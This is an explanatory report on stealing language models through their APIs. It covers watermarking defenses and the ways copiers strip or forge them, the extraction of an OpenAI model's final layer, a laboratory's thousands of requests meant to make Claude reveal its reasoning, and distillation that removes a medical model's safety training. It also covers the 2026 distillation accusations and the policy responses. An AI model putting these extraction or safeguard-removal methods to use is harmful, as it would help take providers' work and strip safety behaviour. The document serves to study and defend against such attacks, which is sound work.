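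| Task | Copy | Passes through the data | Score on real data | Planted answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Without planted answers | 3 | 77.8 | 2.8% |
| | With planted answers | 3 | 77.3 | 52.8% |
| | With planted answers | 10 | 76.8 | 87.2% |
| SQuAD | Without planted answers | 3 | 86.2 | 0.0% |
| | With planted answers | 3 | 86.3 | 5.7% |
| | With planted answers | 10 | 84.8 | 74.7% |

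The planted answers hardly affected the copies' quality, so a copier would not notice them from test scores. The number a copy memorized depended heavily on how long the copier trained it. After the usual three passes, the SQuAD copy repeated only about five of the 88 answers exactly. Even five would be hard to explain as coincidence, since the copy trained without planted answers repeated none.

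The method is awkward for a large service. One in 1,000 queries from honest customers gets a deliberately wrong answer. Because the provider does not know which customers are copiers, it has to store the wrong answers it gives to everyone. To test a suspected copy, it then has to submit the same queries to that service, whose operator may charge for each one.

Krishna and colleagues also note that the provider can test a copy only if its owner offers it to the public, so a company that uses a copy internally is safe from detection. They add that a copier who expects planted answers can try to keep the copy from memorizing or repeating them.

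### Marking translations

Providers can mark generated text without giving wrong answers. *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) describes a method developed at Google to recognize the company's own output and avoid training on it, rather than to catch copying. Google trained its translator on translated pages from the web, and many of these were machine translations. Among the pages it had collected with English versions, 50.6% of the Tagalog content and 44.5% of the Hindi content came from sites that used automatic translation modules.

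Their system generated 100 translations of each sentence and ran them through a secret hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking string of zeros and ones. It then favored translations whose strings had more ones, if their quality was close to the best. In ordinary text, about half the digits should be ones. If a document had significantly more, Google had probably translated it.

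The method recognized 85% of Google's French translations, by word count, while lowering BLEU by 0.2. For Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, it recognized more than 90% with the same loss. It wrongly flagged about 2% to 6% of unmarked text. That error rate is acceptable for filtering training data, where a mistake discards one usable document, but it would be far too high for accusing a competitor.

Changing one word of a sentence changes its whole hash. Venugopal and colleagues therefore also tried hashing short runs of three to five words, so that an edit would affect only the runs containing it. This made the mark harder to remove by accident but lowered the recognition rate for French to 77%.

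A mark that survives in text may not survive in a model trained on that text. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, He, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained copies on translations marked in this way. The copy learned the preference when the hash covered single words, but the researchers could not detect the mark when the hash covered three-word runs or whole sentences. A preference for certain words is easy to learn, but the hash of a sentence has no visible connection to its wording.

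### Turning word choices into evidence

Their own watermark was therefore a simple preference for certain words. In one version, the provider makes a secret list of common adjectives and finds one or more synonyms for each. A hash function then picks one word from each group, and the service always uses that word. If the hash picks "outstanding" from a group that also contains "great", customers never see "great" in a translation. The other version uses words with both American and British spellings and fixes one spelling for each.

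To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it text and counts the words from the secret list. Let n be the number of times any word from one of the groups appears, and k the number of times it is the chosen word. The ratio k/n is the hit rate. If each group contains R words and an innocent model chooses among them evenly, the probability of at least k hits is

Pr(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) (1/R)ⁱ (1 − 1/R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

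where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The researchers calculate the probability of k or fewer hits in the same way, take the smaller of the two and double it. The result is the p-value, the probability that an innocent model would produce a count at least this lopsided. These examples all have a hit rate of 90%:

| Words found | Hits | Words in each group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
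| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 18 | 3 | 0.0000005 |

More text makes the evidence stronger. So do larger synonym groups, because a model that isn't a copy is less likely to pick the chosen word from three than from two. In the German–English experiment, a copy marked with two-word groups had a p-value below 10⁻⁴, and one marked with three-word groups had a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

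The mark was detectable in the copy even when only a tenth of the copy's training data was marked. It also remained detectable when the copier sent the API transcripts of talks or legal texts instead of the victim's own training sentences. The mark lowered the copies' scores by at most half a BLEU point.

Some substitutions were worse than you would expect from the scores. In one summary, a copy had changed "a great deal of individual variability" to "a outstanding deal". A customer would notice this error, and a copier might too.

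The statistics also rest on less data than the small p-values suggest. The spelling watermark had a 100% hit rate on the translation test, with a reported p-value below 10⁻⁴, but that works out to only about 15 to 17 words in the 200 test sentences.

A more serious problem is that the test assumes an independently trained model chooses evenly among synonyms. In English, "great" is much more common than "outstanding". If the hash picks the more common word, every independently trained model will tend to match the provider's choice. If it picks the rarer one, every such model will tend not to match, and the formula produces a low p-value for that too. The researchers guard against the second case by first requiring a high hit rate. In their tests, copies without the watermark had about the expected hit rate overall, so the two kinds of imbalance seem to have roughly canceled out, though they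 might not with a short word list. A provider would make a better case by testing several systems known to be independent and showing that the suspected copy differs from all of them.

### Hiding the mark

This kind of watermark changes how often the chosen words appear, so a copier can compare the service's output with ordinary text and look for words that have become unusually common or rare. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the marked words stood out clearly in such a comparison, and introduced a watermark that leaves the overall word frequencies almost unchanged.

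CATER makes the choice of word depend on its grammatical context. Suppose "area" and "region" are normally equally common, both after pronouns and after articles. The service could always write "area" after a pronoun and "region" after an article. If the two contexts occur equally often, each word still makes up half the total. In general, the method looks for rules that keep

Σ P̂(w | c) P(c) ≈ P(w), summed over all contexts c,

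while making P̂(w | c), the new frequency of the word w in each context, as different as possible from the old one.

The rules are harder to find when they depend on more detailed contexts. With 36 grammatical categories, there are 36 contexts if a rule uses one neighboring word, 1,296 if it uses two and 46,656 if it uses three. Many of the detailed contexts occur only a few times in the text a copier collects. If two words are equally likely and a context occurs three times, the same word will appear all three times in a quarter of cases by chance. Someone searching for contexts in which the same word always appears will therefore find many that the provider did not alter.

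He and colleagues compared the methods on German–English copies. A lower p-value means stronger evidence.

| Watermark | p-value for the copy | Copy's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.1 | 31.1 |
| 2011 method, single words | below 10⁻² | 30.4 |
| 2011 method, whole sentences | above 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Fixed spellings | below 10⁻¹³ | 31.1 |
| Fixed synonyms | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 30.8 |
| CATER | below 10⁻⁷ | 30.8 |

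CATER's mark is better hidden but gives weaker evidence of copying, and the evidence weakens further when the mark takes more neighboring words into account. The mark is also easier to dilute, since it works only if more than half of the copy's training data carries it. However, a general tool for deleting suspicious words did not remove it. The tool raised the p-value, which still stayed below 10⁻⁵, and lowered the copy's BLEU score by 3.8 points.

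He and his colleagues worry that a company might use weak evidence to sue an innocent competitor, and suggest that judges require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. Some of their own copies would probably not have met this standard. In tests with large pretrained networks as victims and three kinds of network as copies, they reported p-values below 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Some copies without a watermark had p-values reported only as above 10⁻². A provider could strengthen a real case by collecting more text from the suspect, but it would have to decide in advance how much, because testing repeatedly until the result looks convincing would make false accusations more likely.

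### Marks for embeddings and chatbots

Some companies sell embeddings, the vectors that an encoder produces, for customers to use in their own classifiers. Embeddings contain no words to replace, so a 2023 method called EmbMarker adds a secret vector to the embedding of any text that contains certain trigger words, in proportion to their number. A copy trained on these embeddings learns to add the secret vector too.

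Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024) showed in *WARDEN* that a copier could estimate the secret vector and remove it. On film reviews, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to above 0.04, while the accuracy of a classifier built on the embeddings fell from 93.1% to 90.5%. Their improved version uses several secret vectors and counts a match with any of them as evidence of copying. This makes complete removal harder, but it also makes an innocent model more likely to be flagged. With five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, so the provider would need a stricter threshold for each test.

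Pang and colleagues had chatbots mark their own answers. Their system adds an instruction such as "Use special words as watermarks in your text" to each user's question and records the words the model uses as marks. They collected 4,000 marked answers from ChatGPT and trained three open models on them. The copies used the recorded words significantly more often than models trained on unmarked ChatGPT answers did. The method works poorly for very short answers. When GPT-4o had to answer in at most five tokens, it included a mark less than a quarter of the time.

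The provider then sends the suspect's past queries to the suspected model, so it must first know which account to look at. Pang and colleagues also accept a p-value below 0.05 as proof, the same threshold Venugopal and colleagues used for filtering web pages. That threshold is 50,000 times higher than the one CATER recommends for courts.

Watermarks that favor certain words as the model writes have given much stronger results. The service uses a secret key to score each possible next word based on the preceding words, and chooses high-scoring words slightly more often. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive if a student model trained on the text picks up the same preference. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even when the test questions were not in the training data. The translation copies of 2021 had failed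 to learn patterns that also depended on short runs of words, so the difference probably lies in the strength of the mark and the capacity of the student.

*TextSeal* (2026) tested three such watermarks on a Qwen model with three billion parameters. The researchers gave the student the beginning of a text it had trained on, recorded its top prediction for the next word, and repeated this throughout the text. They counted each short run of words only once per text, because the student might simply be repeating a marked word it had just read. The test detected all three watermarks in the student, far beyond the threshold for statistical significance. It requires access to the student's predictions at every step, which a competitor's chatbot might not provide.

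A mark can pass even to a student that never sees the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only graded the student's answers, slightly favoring certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The student acquired these preferences, which remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove them weakened them more. The paper also cites an August 2026 Anthropic post, "How Claude's text watermark works", so at least one large provider has taken up text watermarks.

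*Unified attacks to large language model watermarks* (2025) reports that copiers can remove inherited watermarks or forge them, with little loss of quality. Forgery is more troubling for a court because someone could make an innocent company's model look like a copy.

### What the contracts add

A provider also needs a rule that the copier has broken. In 2020, Google and Microsoft already had terms that prohibited using their output to build competing translators. Pang and colleagues report that OpenAI's terms similarly ban using ChatGPT's output to train competing models, and that OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account after ByteDance did so.

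Pang and colleagues call commercial training on another model's output a clear infringement of intellectual property, but the rule they cite is a term in OpenAI's contract, and breaking a contract is different from infringing a property right. A contract generally binds only the customer who accepted it, and others can collect the chatbot answers and machine translations that people publish all over the web. A watermark could show that a model had learned from a provider's output, but not who had collected that output or what they had agreed to. The provider would need its account records to establish that, which is why Pang and colleagues begin with the suspect's past queries. Suspending an account stops further queries, but the customer keeps the answers already collected.

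## How much of this carried over to large language models?

The basic procedure carried over, but most of the rest changed because the copier now wants a chatbot or a coding agent instead of a classifier or a translator.

| | BERT models, 2019 | Translators, 2020 | Large language models, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier wants | One task | One language direction | Broad skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools |
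| Queries | Random words, scrambled Wikipedia text | Public sentences | Tasks written by people or models, users' real conversations |
| What the API returns | A label or short answer, sometimes with probabilities | One translation | Long texts, usually without probabilities or the full reasoning |
| What the copy starts from | Public BERT | Random weights | A large model that already handles language and code |
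| Number of queries | 9,427 to 392,702 in the main experiment | About 2.1 to 4.5 million | 52,000 for Alpaca, over 151 million in the largest alleged campaign |
| Success | A test score close to the victim's | BLEU close to the service's | A better model of the copier's own |

Krishna and colleagues wanted a copy that performed the victim model's one task. Close agreement with one victim is no longer the goal when a company trains its chatbot on a competitor's answers. The company has no use for the competitor's mistakes, and it can learn from several models at once, as Xu and colleagues did with pairs of commercial services.

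### Learning the style without the knowledge

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, an early imitation of a commercial language model. They started from Meta's LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model that could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with example tasks, had it generate and answer new ones, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the 52,000 results. The queries cost less than $500. In a small blind comparison by the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times.

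*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such copies were as good as they seemed. Wallace had led the translation study. The team fine-tuned public models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes made the copies worse. Raters notice style at once and seldom check facts, so they could easily miss that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout without its knowledge.

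The same paper also supports the earlier work. Training the copy on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question improved it considerably on that kind. Copying a single task still worked, but copying general ability from a mix of conversations did not. A larger base model helped more than additional imitation data, much as starting from XLNet had produced a better copy of a BERT victim than starting from BERT.

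In *Model Leeching*, Birch and colleagues (2023) repeated the SQuAD experiment on a live service. They spent $50 having ChatGPT answer SQuAD questions, then trained a much smaller model on the answers. The copy scored 87 F1 and gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Using the copy to prepare attacks on ChatGPT raised their success rate by 11%. So both steps of the early research, copying a model and then attacking it through the copy, worked on a large language model for a single task.

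### Learning from worked solutions

Later experiments partly overturned the pessimistic conclusion about broader skills. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, most of which included the steps leading to the answer. One of the fine-tuned models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. DeepSeek used its own model's output, so this was ordinary distillation rather than extraction, but it showed that a model can acquire a real ability from another model's text alone.

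The two results are compatible. By 2025, base models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and worked solutions probably taught them how to use it. The chat answers of 2023 gave weaker models facts they lacked, but no method for finding them. A worked solution also contains far more training material than a bare answer, just as a translation contains more than a sentiment label.

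Outsiders have used the same approach. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

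Companies therefore have a reason to hide their models' reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a copier using an API can learn only from the model's outputs, not the underlying scores. In 2019, hiding the probabilities had lowered the BERT copies' accuracy by less than a point. Hiding the reasoning appears to matter more, judging by how hard some companies worked to get around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests designed to make Anthropic's model, Claude, reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

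Anthropic also reports that student models in its own experiments improved significantly at coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the companies it accuses had collected. It gives no scores or sample sizes, so the claim is hard to compare with DeepSeek's published results.

A copy may learn a skill without the restrictions that came with it. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes copying a medical language model into a network of a different design, using only harmless questions. The copy's safety training collapsed. One likely reason is that a model never refuses harmless questions, so the copy had no refusals to learn from. Anthropic states that its safeguards do not transfer to distilled models, but a copier can choose to preserve them. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Liang and colleagues that copies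 a model's safety behavior along with its abilities.

### Calculating a layer of a commercial model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) calculated part of the original model's weights instead of training a student. Their method resembles the one Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used to calculate a classification head, except that the attacker does not know the vectors that go into the layer.

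A language model's last layer turns a hidden vector h, with d numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W h,

where W is a table of weights with d columns. Suppose an attacker collects the scores for n prompts and puts them side by side in a table Q. Then

Q = W H,

where the columns of H are the n unknown hidden vectors. However many prompts the attacker sends, Q has at most d independent columns. If d is 2, for example, the scores for any third prompt are a weighted sum of the first two sets, provided those two are independent. An attacker who has seen (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1) and then gets (2, 3, 7) can check that the third is twice the first plus three times the second. By finding the point at which new prompts stop adding anything independent, the attacker learns d. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown square table. It leaves that ambiguity because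 many pairs of W and H produce the same scores.

Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores, but some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the list by raising the scores of different tokens in turn. They recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

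This extraction from live services was mathematically exact apart from the ambiguity, but it did not produce a working model. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues needed to extract only the head to complete their copy because the encoder below it was public. In a commercial language model, the layers below W are secret and perform most of the computation.

### What Anthropic says it found

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. By comparison, Krishna and colleagues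 would have needed 14 free accounts to run their sentiment queries.

The alleged campaigns did more than collect answers for a student model to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This method, which has no counterpart in the early experiments, trains the student on its own attempts and doesn't require Claude's answers.

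The queries were different too. Gibberish was enough to copy a sentiment classifier, but a coding assistant's value lies in long replies to sensible tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would look innocent from one customer but became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* starts from the same observation, that each query may look plausible even when the pattern across many does not.

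In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese companies. The largest alleged campaign, by Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Some of the requests contained sensitive data, including what Anthropic believes was surveillance footage from a user linked to the Chinese military. Another company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

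Someone who buys conversations to copy a model does not have to query it, so limits on accounts and requests do not directly prevent this. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this method harder to block than direct collection.

### How the traffic compares with 2020

Wallace and colleagues sent 4,468,840 sentences to each service to imitate one direction of translation. The last column of the table gives the other query counts as multiples of that number. The counts from 2026 are Anthropic's.

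| Collector | Period | Queries or exchanges | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, MNLI copy | 2019 | 392,702 | 0.09 |
| Wallace and colleagues, one English–German imitation | 2020 | 4,468,840 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 0.03 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 0.8 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | 2.9 |
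| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | 34 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 2.7 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 0.8 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 0.09 |

The request counts alleged in February are smaller than the word "industrial" suggests. All three companies together had allegedly sent fewer than four times as many requests as one academic project used to imitate one translator. DeepSeek had allegedly sent less than half as many as were used to make a single copy of an MNLI model. But at Alibaba's alleged peak rate, all the queries in the translation experiment could have been sent in a day and a half.

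Counting requests understates the difference in volume, because the sentences in the translation study averaged 143 characters, while one exchange with a coding agent can fill many pages. At four characters per token, the English text in that study came to very roughly 160 million tokens. American security agencies put the Chinese companies' total at "billions of tokens".

But not every exchange necessarily became a training example. Anthropic attributes more than three million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help build its own training systems. The counts measure traffic, and only the companies know how much of it they trained on.

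### What outsiders can check

Some use of American models' answers is beyond dispute because the researchers involved published papers about it. AsiaOne reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined, scored and then used to train small versions of Qwen. A team from the delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in February 2026 that it had used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents. These papers don't establish that anyone used fake accounts or collected answers in enormous volumes.

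Those parts of the story rest mainly on Anthropic's own records. Anthropic attributes the February campaigns with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company can see such activity in its own logs, but Anthropic did not publish its logs with the announcement, so readers cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it had long supported.

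Other American companies and the government have made similar accusations. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distill OpenAI's models. OpenAI said most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Google also published an account of distillation attempts. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo quoted by ASIS International.

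In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the most sweeping official statement, a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills involved but do not give the supporting evidence.

The advisory states that DeepSeek used certain American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant newer versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek later updated both, but the dates as printed cannot all be right.

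### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, Kratsios made an accusation that drew a specific public rebuttal. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale and using it to develop Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model.

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, he joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some stressed K3's technical innovations.

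Xia's timetable is a good argument against Moonshot having built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It does not rule out a last round of fine-tuning on them, which can take as little as a few days, or the use of older Claude models. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data for K3. Anthropic, however, describes that summer's campaigns as attacks on its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes in any detail was by Zhipu, which gave up. The public documents therefore leave the claim about K3 unproven.

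### Common practice or theft?

Defenders of the accused companies argue that distillation is a widely used technique. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, made this argument to China's state-run Global Times and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the paper's request for comment when the article appeared. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the US Commerce Department in July, and that they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

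Several American companies worry about the same confusion between the technique and its abuse. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter on July 24 that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed. The signatories urged policymakers not to conflate legitimate ways of developing models with unauthorized data collection, and they wanted specific legal and commercial remedies instead of broad restrictions. In August, Meta released a model with public weights and openly described its use of distillation.

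Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

These arguments address only part of the complaint. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and objects to false identities, breaches of contract and access from countries it does not serve. It also alleges that the resellers' networks used stolen payment cards and other people's passwords. If companies did this, the popularity of distillation would not excuse it. But proof of fraud would not show how much the answers had improved a competitor's model, which is the question behind most of the proposed policies.

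The law is also unsettled. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

### How much it contributed

An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had nearly caught up. But according to AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had published genuine innovations.

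In the early experiments, Krishna and colleagues, like Wallace and colleagues, knew both models' scores and which answers had gone into the copy. For the Chinese models, outsiders know the final scores but have only disputed estimates of the traffic. They have no comparison between a model trained with the American answers and the same model trained without them, and only the companies could easily make one. Distillation very likely helped, since worked solutions improved DeepSeek's own student models, but no published evidence shows precisely how much.

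Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If this is right, answers from American models mattered to Z.ai's plans, and the defenses had begun to work. The claim comes from one unnamed person, though, and Z.ai could still make progress in other ways. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, which used a new design on top of an existing one.

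### What governments and companies did next

Anthropic has made Claude's answers less useful for training. It reports that Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, and that with Fable 5.1 the company began preventing new API accounts from altering the text before that reasoning. Anthropic also requires some suspicious accounts to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to go further and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. This is close to the defense that Wallace and colleagues tried on their own translator in 2020, and it carries a similar risk for honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

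The US government has so far relied more on cooperation with companies and on chip controls than on penalties for distillation. In a memorandum of June 5, described by Caixin Global, the president told agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, because of distillation, although Zhipu was already on the list. Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to pass the bill. China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models.

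On November 19, a Commerce Department rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all of that computing power. On November 20, in a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. In July, Uren (2026) had already doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States could win this contest.

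### Who cites the early papers

Researchers who study extraction trace their subject to the early experiments. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) groups the copying of BERT models and translators with the 2024 recovery of weights from commercial language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* cites Krishna and colleagues when it lists the kinds of queries copiers have used, from random words to questions about a specialized field.

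Later papers sometimes describe the early findings imprecisely. *DistillGuard* says the BERT copies nearly equalled their victims, which is fair for sentiment analysis but not for MNLI. It also distinguishes its own subject, training a student on a teacher's outputs, from earlier attempts to recover weights or architecture. That distinction fits the work of Carlini and colleagues, but Krishna and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's outputs. Xu and colleagues made copies that outperformed the originals. *Let Them Steal* attributes this to careful selection of queries, but the main advantage was that the copier trained on texts from its own field.

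The earlier work had less influence on people who build chatbots. Alpaca took its method from Self-Instruct, a 2022 technique in which a language model writes training tasks from a few examples. Distillation is older than the BERT study. The methods that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese companies, such as collecting worked solutions and using a model as a grader, also owe little to the earlier experiments with random words and translated news. An engineer who knew how to distill a model and had access to Claude could have thought of them without reading either paper.
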